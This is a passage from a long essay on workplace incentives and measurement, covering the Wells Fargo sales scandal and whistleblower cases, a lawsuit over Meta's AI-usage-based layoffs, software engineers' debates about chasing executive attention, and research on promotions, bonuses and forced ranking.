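Still, most people who missed their targets seem to have kept their jobs. The directors say the bank was dismissing roughly 1,000 branch-network staff a year for sales violations, or about 1% of the total, which implies a workforce of around 100,000. The 8,520 dismissals the OCC cites come to about 1,500 a year, or 1.5% of that workforce. Far more than 1.5% must have fallen short, because the U.S. Department of Justice found that employees largely missed their goals even after the bank began lowering them during the year.

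The risk was probably higher for bankers and branch managers than for the average employee. These figures also leave out people who resigned before the bank could dismiss them. In 2010, 27% of Wells Fargo's personal bankers left, compared with 23% at other financial companies. If sales pressure explains the whole difference, it drove out another 4 bankers in every 100 that year.

### What happened to people who objected

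By 2012 some regional leaders were regularly telling Tolstedt and her team that the goals were too high and encouraged worthless sales. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, was among the most outspoken. Tolstedt's team generally took such complaints as attempts to negotiate easier targets and lowered the goals only slightly for 2013.

Pam Conboy did what the bank rewarded. She took Arizona from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure, and Tolstedt sent other regional leaders to study her methods. The board dismissed her for cause only in February 2017, after she had run the region for about ten years. It gave credit to senior leaders who had challenged the goals in good faith.

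Junior employees complained too. One wrote to Tolstedt and the bank's general counsel in 2012 that management had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. Complaints to the bank's ethics line rose every year from 2006 to 2014.

At least two managers who reported suspected fraud lost their jobs. Both took their cases to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that investigates many whistleblower complaints. One, in Los Angeles, had told his superiors and the ethics line that he suspected two subordinates of fraud. Wells Fargo forced him out in 2010. In April 2017, OSHA ordered the bank to rehire him and pay $5.4 million, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017).

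The other managed a branch in Pomona, California, and reported at least three private bankers. The bank dismissed her in September 2011. Nearly six years later, OSHA ordered it to reinstate her and pay $577,500, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower*. Wells Fargo disputed both findings and said it would ask for full hearings. It told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the Pomona order was preliminary and that nobody had yet heard the case on its merits.

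Two cases don't show how often the bank punished people for speaking up. The directors' lawyers said they had found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and unfinished. They had read ten case files closely and approached 11 former employees, three of whom agreed to talk. The bank's employment lawyers separately checked the files of 885 employees who had either called the ethics line and faced discipline within a year or publicly claimed retaliation. They marked eight files as raising concerns. The directors' report has faced renewed scrutiny, according to American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look*.

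Personnel files may also fail to reveal retaliation. When most employees miss their targets, a manager who wants to get rid of a complainer can discipline her for low sales, and her file will look like many others.

Such disputes continued after Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals in 2016. *Wells Fargo Ordered to Pay Over $22M, Allegedly Violated Whistleblower Protection Provisions* (Saurman, 2022) describes a case separate from the cross-selling scandal, in which a senior manager in the Chicago area reported alleged price-fixing and said they had been told to falsify customer information. The bank dismissed the manager in 2019.

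### Who gained from the extra accounts?

The bank reported products per household to investors, and an unused account raised that number just as much as one that customers used. In 2013 the number rose by 0.11. The bank got 0.04 of that by counting a type of product it had previously left out, and the rest came from accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year. The bank announced record cross-selling that year, although its customers were not using any more of its products.

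It is harder to say whether the pressure was good for the company over time. Unused accounts cost money to run, and the bank's market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the scale of the misconduct became public in September 2016. But the OCC also alleges that the pressure produced more legitimate sales and was highly profitable. Tolstedt's head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. If he was right that this brought in good accounts, the bank may have benefited for years before the scandal hurt it.

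Customers lost less money than you might expect from the size of the settlement. Wells Fargo had refunded them at least $42.9 million by November 2019, and the directors' consultants found that only 1.7% of the accounts customers never funded had incurred fees that the bank failed to reverse. But the bank had also misused people's personal information and damaged some of their credit ratings, and one customer called it "a form of identity theft". Until 2015 many executives believed that customers had suffered no harm, because they were counting only fees and penalties.

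When a banker declined to open a second account that a customer would never use, she saved the bank a little money and did the customer no harm, but she also made the bank's published figure slightly worse, and her manager saw only a missed sale.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

Wells Fargo's staff at least knew which number could get them fired. In *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, Ortutay and Olson (2026) describe a dispute over which numbers counted. Meta had said it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and 26 of them sued in federal court in July 2026. They claim that the company chose people partly from records of keystrokes and activity, dashboards of AI token use, and rankings that algorithms helped to produce.

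All 26 had taken legally protected leave, such as parental or medical leave, and they say Meta did not adjust for this when it used their scores. Suppose two engineers use the same number of tokens on every day they work, but one is on leave for four months out of six. Her total will be a third of his. Meta could remove the difference by dividing each total by days worked.

Meta says that the claims "lack merit" and that people made the decisions, not AI. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a manager can look at a dashboard and still make the decision himself. When the employees filed the suit, no court had tested their claims. All 26 still worked at Meta then, and departures were due to begin on 22 July.

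The employees in this case had been away from work, which is different from refusing to use AI. Even if they win, leave and disability laws would not protect an engineer who avoids AI because she finds it slows her down. The case could still help her by revealing whether token use affected who lost their jobs. If the plaintiffs are right, layoffs were based partly on the kind of number that won people joke titles on Meta's leaderboard.

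### What makes refusal affordable?

Savings give an employee time to find another job, but few people could live on them until a legal case ends. The Los Angeles manager waited more than six years for an order that the bank then contested. A household that spends $4,000 a month would need $288,000 to last six years.

Demand for her skills may therefore matter more. The Los Angeles manager had good appraisals and was right about the fraud, but she had not found work in banking since 2010, according to Business Insurance's *Wells Fargo ordered to reinstate fired whistleblower, pay $54 million* (the article's text gives the award as $5.4 million). The Pomona manager found a job at another bank in the area, her lawyer says in American Banker's *Feds may order Wells Fargo to rehire a second whistleblower*. Ordinary branch staff had less bargaining power, since Tolstedt reportedly believed that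 people would always be willing to work in the branches. After the scandal, though, the bank set up a programme to rehire former employees, including those who had left because of sales pressure.

A sympathetic manager can also make refusing less risky. Many Wells Fargo regions did not copy Arizona's methods, so a banker's experience depended heavily on where she worked. But managers had targets too, and sales made up a third of the requirements for a district manager's bonus. A branch manager could perhaps protect one banker if the others sold enough to make up the difference, but she risked a warning like the one for reaching 98% if she protected everyone.

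Professional licensing gives an employee a reason to refuse that her boss may take seriously, because losing her licence would also affect her at her next job. Bank regulators have a similar power to bar people from the industry. In the OCC's *Report and Recommendation* (2022), an administrative judge recommended bans for the branch network's former risk officer and the bank's former chief auditor, with penalties of $10 million and $7 million. The OCC says eight other former executives paid a total of $43.2 million. These penalties came years after the misconduct, so they may have little influence on an employee with a target to meet this week.

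Unions can help by negotiating contracts that require a good reason for dismissal and let employees appeal to an outside arbitrator. With such a contract, Wells Fargo would have had to defend firing people under a sales plan that it expected half its regions to miss, and it might have struggled. As early as 2004, an internal report warned that the bank was losing unemployment-insurance cases involving people it had dismissed for gaming its sales incentives, and that judges had disparaged those incentives.

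Whistleblower law protects a narrower group. In the Pomona case, OSHA relied on two federal laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Consumer Financial Protection Act, according to EHS Today's *Wells Fargo Must Reinstate, Pay Back Wages to Former Branch Manager*. The manager had to have reasonably believed she was reporting fraud, and her report had to be part of the reason for her dismissal. These laws would not protect a banker who quietly sold customers only what they needed and lost her job for missing her target, because she had not reported anything. Nor would they protect an engineer at the online shop who repairs the checkout instead of building the recommendation panel, because asking her to build it is legal even if the panel is a waste of money.

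## When can an employee ignore executive attention and still advance?

An engineer who repairs the checkout instead of building the recommendation panel probably risks her next promotion more than her job. Software engineers disagree about how large that risk is. Sean Goedecke thinks that anyone who wants a promotion should work on whatever executives are watching. Lalit Maganti has reached senior staff engineer at Google, two levels above senior engineer, and says he got there by spending nearly a decade on internal tools.

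### The spotlight

Goedecke, in *Software engineering under the spotlight*, compares a technology company to a dimly lit factory with one spotlight, which the chief executive can point at only one or two projects at a time. The chief executive wants daily updates on those projects, and if another team is holding them up, somebody several levels above that team will step in. Everyone else gets by as best they can. Goedecke estimates that a project done visibly well under the spotlight counts five to ten times as much towards promotion as other work, and says that a month of hard work there is worth a year of it elsewhere.

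These are one engineer's impressions, but even the lowest figure would make a big difference. Suppose an engineer spends two months of the year on a project the chief executive is watching and ten on ordinary work. If each watched month counts as five ordinary ones, her year is worth 20 months towards promotion, compared with 12 for a colleague who did only ordinary work. Goedecke therefore suggests working at 80 or 90% effort most of the time, to have something in reserve. He warns that a bad mistake on a watched project can permanently damage an engineer's reputation at the company.

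He considers the extra reward fair, because companies reward people who work towards the company's goals. That justifies the extra reward only if the watched project is worth about five times as much to the company. An executive may also be watching it because it is late, or because she has to present it next month.

Goedecke doesn't tell everyone to seek executive attention. Engineers who seek it are always changing teams, which makes it harder to form lasting relationships with colleagues, and they work executive hours for much less than executive pay. He sees nothing wrong with preferring quiet technical work, but says that engineers who choose it "shouldn't then complain about the consequences".

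### Nearly a decade on one tool

Maganti, in *Why I Ignore The Spotlight as a Staff Engineer*, agrees that this describes teams that build products for the public. But his own team makes Perfetto, software that records and displays traces, detailed timelines of what a phone or a program was doing. Thousands of engineers who work on Android, Chrome and other Google software use it. Executives don't compete to direct such a team, so its members mostly decide for themselves what would help those engineers. The team has struggled to hire product managers because, Maganti says, Google's career ladder for them favours splashy public launches.

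His main example is Bigtrace. In early 2023 he noticed that teams across Google were collecting enormous numbers of traces and struggling to analyse them, often with fragile software they had written themselves. He spent most of that year building prototypes while working on other projects, and asked the engineers who had complained what they needed. His team built and launched the system around the end of the year. It now processes more than 2 billion traces a month, and more than 100 engineers use it in their daily work.

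Maganti argues that Bigtrace would not exist if he had moved to a new project in 2023. He says a successor would have heard the same complaints without seeing what they had in common, and that engineers who had known him for years gave him franker answers. This is plausible but impossible to check, since another team might have built something similar and Maganti might have built something equally useful elsewhere. His example shows an engineer can spend most of a year on research nobody asked for and still advance. But he was also working on other projects, so he presumably had other work to show at his reviews.

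### Who vouches for the engineer?

Maganti needed another way to show that his work mattered. He relies partly on senior engineers in other teams. If one of them tells her vice-president that her team cannot debug the next Pixel phone without Perfetto, that opinion travels across to Maganti's side of the company and down to his manager. His case for promotion then includes statements from such engineers. He calls this route the "shadow hierarchy". He also uses records of how many bugs engineers have fixed with the tools, which important teams depend on the tools, how widely engineers use them and how much data the tools handle.

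So he has not ignored rewards. In a Hacker News discussion of his essay, copied on frontpage, he says that he hasn't avoided the "career metagame", which he thinks varies by environment. He makes a very active effort to tell engineers about his projects. He doesn't ask executives for their highest priority and then work on that, but they still hear about his work from the people who use it.

Users' testimony is probably better evidence of a tool's value than a good presentation, because they know whether the tool helped. A senior engineer who vouches for a useless tool also risks her reputation, although friends could still trade favours. Usage numbers are easier to inflate. Two billion traces a month is about 20 million for each of the 100 daily users, so computers must process most of them unattended, and the total could double without helping anybody. One participant in the frontpage discussion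 recalls a colleague who added delays to his code so he could later remove them and report the improvement.

Maganti's success also doesn't show how often his approach works. Suppose 200 engineers stay with internal tools for eight years and 10 of them reach his level. Any of those 10 could truthfully write the same essay, and readers would learn nothing about the other 190. He admits that luck helped him find a good team, but points out that staying was a choice and names five other similarly stable Android teams. But a stable team doesn't necessarily get its members promoted.

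He has also had the same manager since he joined Google, which few employees can arrange. Goedecke writes in *How good engineers write bad code at big companies* that the average employee of a big technology company stays only a year or two. One critic of Maganti's essay wrote that his approach works until the leadership changes. A reorganisation can also break up the teams that would have vouched for him, so Maganti's claim that a case based on important users is "immune to executive reorganizations" seems too strong.

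A weaker objection, from one commenter, is that Maganti could ignore executives' priorities only because he was already senior. Maganti replied that he had worked this way since joining Google as a new graduate. Chasing recognition can also fail. Another commenter spent 30 months accepting every extra assignment his managers offered, and a committee still rejected the 18-page case they wrote for him.

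Maganti says his path requires a company profitable enough to maintain internal tools for years, and that it generally doesn't exist at start-ups. A former product manager for Slack's infrastructure team, who says feedback from other teams was also decisive for promotions there, thinks the same route can work at companies with as few as 100 engineers, given the right team and manager. But executives may cut a team first in a downturn if they don't see it as critical, and they may notice critical work only when something breaks.

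### A feature that could wait

Maganti's team was repeatedly asked why Perfetto did not use large language models. He could have built something simple, demonstrated it to leadership and called the product "AI-first", which he says would have been an easy win for his career. He refused, describing his position as "not until it can be done right", because Perfetto's users need exact answers. An engineer investigating a fault that depends on the exact order of events could lose a week looking for a problem that the model had hallucinated.

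Perfetto has since added AI. Maganti's *Perfetto v57* announces a package of instructions that lets coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex record and analyse traces. Many teams inside Google had already built their own AI tools, which he took as a sign of real demand. According to Perfetto's *Cookbook*, the agent writes a query in Perfetto's own language and runs it on the trace. The timings therefore come from the recorded data, though an agent can still write the wrong query or misread the result. Perfetto's developers also have a prototype of a built-in assistant. The draft plan in stevegolton's *Perfetto UI* includes a way to turn the assistant off and lists confident wrong answers and useless features among the risks.

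The downside of the delay was that those teams each built a tool that did only part of the job. But the delay also gave Maganti's team evidence of what engineers wanted before it built anything. A junior engineer might find it harder to refuse, since Maganti says years of delivering reliable tools earned him the political capital to say no.

### Do large companies need heroes?

Goedecke, in *Large tech companies don't need heroes*, goes further and argues that unrewarded work often does the company no good. He uses "hero" to mean an engineer who sacrifices promotions and bonuses to make fixes the company doesn't reward. He excludes ordinary upkeep, such as writing tests and cleaning up old code, which he says companies do reward up to a point.

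Goedecke argues that a large company's success depends on its processes and incentives, which no single engineer controls. Running one part of Google Wave efficiently made little difference if the whole product was doomed. Heroic engineers may even delay reform, because a company that punishes good work and gets it anyway has little reason to change. He would prefer to let such a company suffer for its failings until it adjusts or a better company replaces it.

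In the meantime, he says, people will exploit the hero. Some product managers remember which engineers on other teams they can talk into extra work. Some managers let an engineer spend all her time on coordination they would otherwise have to do themselves, which hurts her chances of promotion.

The warning about exploitation is the best supported of these claims. It fits the experiments in which managers were more willing to give unpaid work to an employee they thought was loyal. An engineer who always put the company first would presumably be easy to exploit. In *Company, team, self*, Larson recalls teaching his teams at Uber to put the company first, the team second and themselves third. He has stopped giving that advice, although he still believes it is correct.

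Goedecke says that the people who exploit heroes don't control promotions or bonuses, so they appeal to the hero's wish to be useful. That is true of a product manager on another team but less true of the hero's own manager, who usually proposes her rating. Before she takes on the coordination, she can ask him to make it one of her goals for the year and learn from his answer how much he values it.

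Heroes probably do help the company. A repair that adds $500,000 to a company worth $500 billion raises its value by only one part in a million, but it is still worth far more than a month of an engineer's time. Teams whose members do more than their jobs require also tend to perform better, although this doesn't prove that the extra work is the cause.

The argument about reform is also hard to reconcile with Goedecke's own premise that the company is too large for one engineer's good work to affect it. If that is true, executives probably won't notice when she stops. Many engineers would have to stop together, and each would be leaving a known fault in place for a reform that might never come.

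### Should engineers act on their own idea of value?

Alex Wennerberg criticises Goedecke's approach in *Software Engineers Are Not Politicians*. In the passages Goedecke quotes in *Software engineers should be a little bit cynical*, Wennerberg grants that the advice probably helps people get along in a large organisation, but thinks it loses "any sort of conception of value". He sees engineers as specialised professionals who should apply their expertise to meaningful problems. He says a company whose engineers begin by doing what their managers say will lose its ability to make money.

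Goedecke answers that he also sees himself as a professional solving meaningful problems, and that people solve almost all such problems through politics. His example is letting GitHub's 150 million users write mathematical notation in their documents, which no engineer could do without persuading and coordinating with many other people. In *Playing politics is how senior engineers protect their team*, he adds that senior engineers owe this effort to junior colleagues, because nobody can have a good reputation on a failing team.

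In *Is it cynical to do what your manager wants?*, Goedecke also argues that it is cynical to ignore managers for the customers' sake, because an engineer who does so must believe that her managers are idiots or don't care about customers. He says he has never worked with an executive who was indifferent to the company's success, but has worked with many engineers who were. He also regards a large company's customers and profits as evidence that its managers are basically competent.

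That last point is hard to reconcile with his essay on heroes, which says that good software at large companies often seems to appear by accident, and that poorly run teams can win in the right niche. If so, an engineer can infer very little from high profits about whether her manager has chosen the right project. Wells Fargo was also large and successful while it was setting its sales targets.

Goedecke's advice leaves more room for professional judgement than Wennerberg's criticism suggests. *It's not your codebase* says that an engineer should explain the risks of a decision, push back hard if it would be catastrophic, and otherwise let her manager decide. The manager probably knows more about the company's finances and about why a feature has to be ready for the annual conference. But Goedecke accepts that it is sensible to resist when a supposed priority is one manager's whim, or when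 the damage to the code would defeat the company's goals. He also concedes that some managers push for quick results because they will have left before the consequences arrive.

Goedecke's *Selling out* describes attitudes to work that range from believing an annual review measures how good a person you are to treating the workplace as an enemy and taking pride in bad reviews. Goedecke mostly keeps his own values to himself at work and behaves as professionally as he can, but he sometimes argues with his managers about priorities. He suspects that never doing so would be a mistake, because occasionally trading off his own values against the company's keeps him from mistaking the company's values for his own. That would also be some protection against value capture.

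Wennerberg accepts that engineers must often compromise and take direction, so the two are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly over whether an engineer should start with her manager's priorities or her own view of what is worth doing. Goedecke, in *You have to know how to drive the car*, credits their discussion with bringing out the point that, either way, an engineer has to know how technology companies work.

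### Do companies learn from failures they can see?

An incident with Perfetto supports Goedecke's claim that quiet fixes hide problems. Perfetto left out some events when it displayed certain traces from PyTorch, a tool for building AI models. A user reported this in January, but Maganti closed the report because PyTorch was violating the file format and he saw no easy fix. He later discovered that the problem affected many people, some of whom were maintaining modified copies of Perfetto or running old versions to avoid it. He writes in *Perfetto v57* that he would have handled it very differently if he had understood this at the start.

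Maganti had already read a report of the failure, though, and it hadn't changed his mind. He changed it when he learned how many people the problem affected, partly with the help of someone outside the team who understood it. The users could have kept their workarounds and still told him about them. Maganti also wanted Perfetto to work, whereas a manager who benefits from a bad incentive has less reason to listen. Wells Fargo, for example, kept its sales goals despite years of employee complaints.

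A company may also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. In the frontpage discussion, an engineer says that every company he has worked for has held regular meetings to honour people who stayed late to finish a release. He often thinks that those people could have prevented the emergency by doing their jobs properly six months earlier. Another participant remembers a bug that stopped many users from logging in. Management treated the engineer who had caused it as a hero because he stayed late to fix it, and his colleagues joked about adding bugs on purpose. Everyone could see these failures, but the companies could still reward the rescues because it wasn't obvious which incentives had caused the failures.

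Customers are harmed while the company learns. Suppose the checkout fault loses three orders an hour, each worth $20 in profit, which comes to about 26,000 orders and $526,000 over a year. Suppose also that leaving it broken for a year has a one in ten chance of persuading the online shop to set up a maintenance team worth $3 million. The expected gain is $300,000, less than the lost profit, so the shop loses by waiting. If the team would be worth $10 million, the shop gains on average, but the customers whose orders failed still get nothing. Customers have already complained for a year without result, which suggests that the chance of reform is low.

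Ruth could avoid most of this by making the repair and telling people about it. She could record how many orders failed before and after, and tell her manager which other work she had delayed. The shop would then have a working checkout and learn what harm its priorities had done. In a note added to his essay on heroes, Goedecke agrees with a commenter that heroes tend never to tell anyone about their work. Companies may fail to learn, and heroes may miss promotions, as much because of this silence as because of the work itself.

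### When each adviser is right

Goedecke's advice about the spotlight suits an engineer whose users are outside the company and whose managers or goals change every few months. It also suits someone new who has no record of reliable work and no colleagues ready to vouch for her. His advice against heroics is most convincing when an engineer's manager knows about her unrewarded work, understands what she gives up to do it and still won't count it, because another year of it is unlikely to change the manager's mind.

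Maganti's path requires users inside the company whose opinions executives respect, a manager who will pass those opinions on, and enough money to keep the team going for years. An engineer considering such a team could ask which members were promoted recently and what they did to earn it. Ruth's checkout repair is an intermediate case. Customers cannot speak for her at her review, but the head of customer support can say that complaints about failed orders have stopped, and the shop's records will show the recovered sales.

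Wennerberg's objection matters most when an engineer has explained the risks and her manager still wants something that will harm customers. If she then follows Goedecke's rule and lets the manager decide, she may do the harm herself, as the bankers who opened unwanted accounts did. If she refuses, she probably can't rely on Maganti's method, because customers seldom know about a harm that somebody prevented.

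## Can companies make rewards follow value?

Goedecke and Maganti tell engineers how to work within a company's reward system, but executives can change that system. MedTech halved its usage target and lost few useful queries, the Chinese graduates did better work when they didn't know who would evaluate them, and Google took promotion decisions away from committees. Other companies have tried larger changes, and there is good evidence for a few of these changes.

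### The best seller or the best manager

A promotion both rewards past work and fills a job. These aims conflict when the person who did best in the old job would not do best in the new one. In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull joked that employees rise until they reach a job they cannot do, an idea that became known as the Peter principle. Benson, Li and Shue tested it in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using the records of 38,843 salespeople at 131 American firms. Of these salespeople, 1,553 became managers between 2005 and 2011.

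The firms favoured top sellers. A salesperson who sold twice as much as a colleague at the same firm was 32% more likely to be promoted in any given month. Benson and colleagues judged managers by how salespeople's results changed when they switched from one manager to another, so no manager got credit for inheriting a strong team. People who had sold twice as much before promotion were worse managers, and each of their subordinates sold about 6% less.

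That comparison could mislead, because a firm that promotes a weak seller has probably noticed some other strength in her. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline candidates, who became managers only because their firm was promoting many people that month. Even among these candidates, those from the top third of sellers made significantly worse managers than those from the bottom third.

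Promoting the best salesperson also takes her away from selling. Suppose one salesperson sells $2 million a year and another sells $1 million. Suppose also that either could manage a team of five, and that each member would sell $1 million if the weaker salesperson were the manager.

| | Promote the better seller | Promote the weaker seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by the one who keeps selling | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
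| Sales by the team of five | $4.7 million | $5.0 million |
| Total | $5.7 million | $7.0 million |

A firm might still be right to promote the better seller, because the hope of promotion can motivate other salespeople. If 25 colleagues who each sell $1 million sold 5.2% more in the hope of being promoted next, the firm would make up the $1.3 million. The firm may also lose better sellers if it passes them over. Salespeople were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later when a teammate with lower sales was promoted instead. A sales figure is also harder to dispute than a manager's opinion of someone's potential, so promoting on sales leaves less room for favouritism and attempts to sway the decision.

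Benson and colleagues estimate that subordinates would sell about 30% more if firms always promoted the team member predicted to get the best results as a manager. That estimate ignores any motivation the salespeople would lose. If the firms are choosing sensibly, promoting on sales must motivate salespeople enough to make up for the lost sales. The firms may not be choosing sensibly, but they seem aware of the problem. Firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, gave less weight to sales when promoting. So did firms where commission made up more of people's pay, and which needed promotion less as an incentive.

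The number of colleagues a salesperson shared credit with on each deal was a better sign of a good manager. Yet firms were less likely to promote people who shared credit widely, and more likely to promote those who always worked alone. This resembles what Bergeron found about citizenship. However, the link between sharing credit and managing well is not statistically reliable among borderline candidates. The link might also disappear if firms promoted people for sharing credit, because salespeople could add one another's names to their deals.

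A company can avoid part of the conflict by giving its best workers more pay and a higher title without making them managers. Software companies do this with ranks such as staff engineer, which Maganti reached at Google. But the company still has to decide whose work deserves the higher rank.

### When can employees trust a promised bonus?

A manager who understands the checkout code could promise Ruth a bonus for repairing it, but no court would enforce the promise. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) work out when a company will keep such a promise anyway.

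In their model, a company that breaks its word saves the bonus once but loses the employee's trust for good. Let T be the company's yearly profit from an employee who trusts it, F its yearly profit from relying on formulas alone after it has lost her trust, and r the interest rate it uses to value future profits. It keeps its promise as long as

bonus ≤ (T − F) / r

If T is $12,000, F is $10,000 and r is 8%, the limit is $25,000, so Ruth can believe a promise of $20,000. If the company expects harder times and T falls to $11,000, the limit drops to $12,500. She should doubt the promise, even if her manager is as honest as before, because his superiors will be tempted to overrule him.

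Better measurement can make this worse. Suppose the shop finds a more accurate way to score repairs, which raises F to $11,000 but T only to $12,200. The limit is now $15,000, because losing Ruth's trust would hurt the shop less. Better measurement can also help. If formulas alone work so poorly that the company would rather not employ her, it gets nothing after breaking its promise. A somewhat better formula then raises T without changing F, so the company can credibly promise more.

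Baker and colleagues use this second case to explain Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment manufacturer in Cleveland. About half of its production workers' pay came from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus. Supervisors based the bonus on dependability, quality, output, and ideas and cooperation, so a worker who raised her piece count by refusing to help others could lose part of her bonus. Workers also put their names on what they made and corrected faults in their own time, much like the installers at Safelite. Pay was about twice the manufacturing average, and productivity was more than twice the industry's.

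The bonuses took about half of the company's pre-tax profits, so it was strongly tempted to cut them. According to Baker and colleagues, it kept the bonuses because the piece rates had made the workers so productive that their trust was worth more than what it would have saved by cutting them.

In 1992, Donald Hastings had been the company's chief executive for 24 minutes when he learned of heavy losses in Europe. He borrowed about $52 million to pay the bonus rather than cancel it, according to Government Executive's *The Perils of Breaking Promises to Employees* (2013). That comes to roughly $17,000 for each of the 3,000 American workers. He also opened the accounts to employees and taught them to read them. Opening the accounts mattered because workers who lose a bonus usually can't tell whether the company is short of money or just mean. A model by Jin Li and Niko Matouschek, which Government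 Executive describes, shows how that suspicion can lower effort even when the company is telling the truth.

In *Creative Management Transforms People into Profits*, Hastings says that 450 employees then gave up a total of 614 weeks of holiday, and that daily sales rose from $1.8 million to $3.1 million. They had some reason to trust him, because when sales fell by 40% in the early 1980s, Lincoln had kept its staff and trained 68 volunteers from its factory and offices to sell welding machines. But Hastings is describing his own success, and the American economy was recovering, so some of the new sales would probably have come anyway.

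Lincoln had more trouble taking its methods abroad. Roberts (1997), in *Lincoln Electric Company in the 1990s*, calls the results of its global expansion "not entirely satisfactory", and a later chief executive restructured the incentive system to suit an international company. Lincoln Electric's *Incentive Management* still lists piecework, a merit-based share of profits and a promise not to lay off eligible employees in a downturn. But the bonus has shrunk. It averaged $10,800 in 2003, according to HeraldNet's *Year-end bonus checks become fewer, smaller* (2003).

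Large companies will find it hard to set pay by personal judgment. Baker and colleagues describe a law firm, a composite that the consultant David Maister wrote up as a teaching case, in which three founders at first divided the profits as they saw fit. They knew everyone's work and could explain their decisions to anyone who complained. After the firm grew, a committee took over, and partners who no longer believed it knew enough about their work demanded objective measures. The committee looked at hours billed and fees collected but refused to publish the weight it gave to each, because it feared that partners would work to the formula. Keeping the weights secret makes gaming harder, but people will accept it only if they trust the committee.

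Trust can also fall when a company's prospects get worse. As IBM's mainframe business declined around 1990, the company pressed employees to take "voluntary" retirement and gave up its policy of lifetime employment. It then relied more on each business unit's measured results, as the formula predicts when T falls.

### From counting drug candidates to judging them

A company can also stop counting something that employees can produce too easily. In the 2000s the drug company AstraZeneca set its research teams targets for the number of candidate drugs they put forward for development. A candidate takes many years to succeed or fail in trials, so a team could meet this year's target with a weak one and have moved on to other work by the time it failed. In 2014 David Cook and other scientists at the company published a review of its failed projects, in which they criticised these targets for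 putting quantity ahead of quality.

From 2011 AstraZeneca asked teams to justify each candidate drug on five points: the biological target, whether the drug reached the right tissue, its safety, which patients would benefit, and its commercial potential. A second article from the company, by Paul Morgan and colleagues in 2018, reported that the share of candidates that got from nomination to the end of phase III, the last large trials before approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

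The improvement is large, but nobody can say how much of it came from dropping the targets. The same reform changed how scientists chose and tested drugs. AstraZeneca also got a new chief executive in 2012, concentrated on fewer diseases and reorganised its laboratories. There was no comparison group, and the people who reported the success worked for the company. A drug candidate nominated in 2012 is very unlikely to have finished phase III by 2016, so the 19% must combine the success rates of different drugs at different stages.

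A team can also game a success rate by dropping every risky idea. If a company puts forward 100 drug candidates and 4% succeed, it gets four drugs. If it becomes more cautious and puts forward only 15, a 19% success rate gives it about three. AstraZeneca's executives would need to look at the number of successful drugs and their value to patients as well as the rate.

The change still has an advantage over most new measures, because it made teams argue for their candidates in front of people who could understand the evidence. The online shop could do something similar by asking two experienced engineers what a repair was worth, instead of counting tickets. This would take some of the engineers' time, and they would need to have nothing to gain from the answer.

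### A dollar for $100,000

If a company gives everybody a share of its profits, an employee no longer gains by raising her own score at the company's expense. But, as with share awards, she also gains very little by increasing those profits. Suppose 10,000 employees divide 10% of profits equally, and Ruth's repair adds $100,000 to profits. The employees' share of that is $10,000, and Ruth receives $1.

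Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that a bonus the airline introduced in February 1995 improved employees' performance, though by this reasoning it should have failed. Continental promised each of its 35,000 hourly employees $65 for every month in which it ranked among the top five airlines for punctuality. Even if a baggage handler's extra care raised the chance of reaching the top five by one in a thousand, a generous estimate, it would earn him on average only six and a half cents a month.

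Around the time Continental introduced the bonus, its managers also communicated more with employees and gave them more discretion, so comparing punctuality before and after the bonus would prove little. An earlier version of the study, *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2000), compares airports where workers could receive the bonus with airports where they could not. This rules out causes that affected every airport, such as better schedules, but not better management if that also reached only eligible workers.

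Knez and Simester attribute the success to employees working in small autonomous groups, whose members could see who was holding up a flight and put pressure on that person. This is plausible, but money alone doesn't explain why they would do so, because a colleague who tells a slow baggage handler to hurry also gains only a few cents and has to endure an awkward conversation. The bonus may have worked mainly by giving everyone the same clear goal and making lateness look like letting the others down. Some employees needed convincing that they had a part in that goal. O'Reilly's *Working Together*, a chapter from a book about the airline's recovery, describes one who asked why people who answered the phones should get a bonus for punctual flights.

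The scheme cost Continental only about $50 per employee a month. The airline had paid out just over $41 million by November 1996, according to Aviation Week's *Continental's on-time employee bonuses reach $3.5 million for November*. By then it had tightened the terms to $65 for a place in the top three and $100 for first place. But punctuality is a performance measure too, and the official rankings count a flight as late only if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. Staff can therefore do more for the bonus by hurrying a flight that would be 16 minutes late than one that would be an hour late, even though passengers on the later flight have more to lose.

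Better evidence comes from small teams. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) offered a bonus to randomly chosen sales teams in a chain of 193 shops with 1,300 employees. Sales rose by 3%, and each dollar of bonus brought in $2.10 of profit. Each shop had only about seven employees, so dilution was a much smaller problem. If seven people shared 10% of the profit from a $100,000 improvement, each would get about $1,430. Friebel and colleagues found that peer pressure did little to stop people from relying on others' efforts. They attribute more of the gain to the way one person's work makes another's more productive. For example, when one assistant keeps the shelves full, the assistant at the till can sell more.

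A bonus for the whole checkout team would therefore give Ruth's colleagues a reason to welcome her repair, and give her a reason to help them. It would not give her a reason to help engineers on other teams who ask. A bonus shared by a larger group would cover more of an employee's useful work, but she would earn less for each contribution.

### Dropping forced ranking

Forced ranking discourages colleagues from helping each other. If one person in a team of ten must receive the lowest rating, an engineer who helps the weakest member improve becomes more likely to receive that rating herself.

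The rule is also inaccurate in small teams. Suppose one employee in ten performs badly, and chance decides which teams the poor performers are in. Of teams of ten, 39% will contain exactly one poor performer and 26% will contain two or more. The other 35% will contain none, so their managers will have to give a low rating to somebody who doesn't deserve it. If a company applies the rule team by team, the number of low ratings will be wrong by about 7 for every 100 employees, compared with about 2 if it applies the rule to groups of 150.

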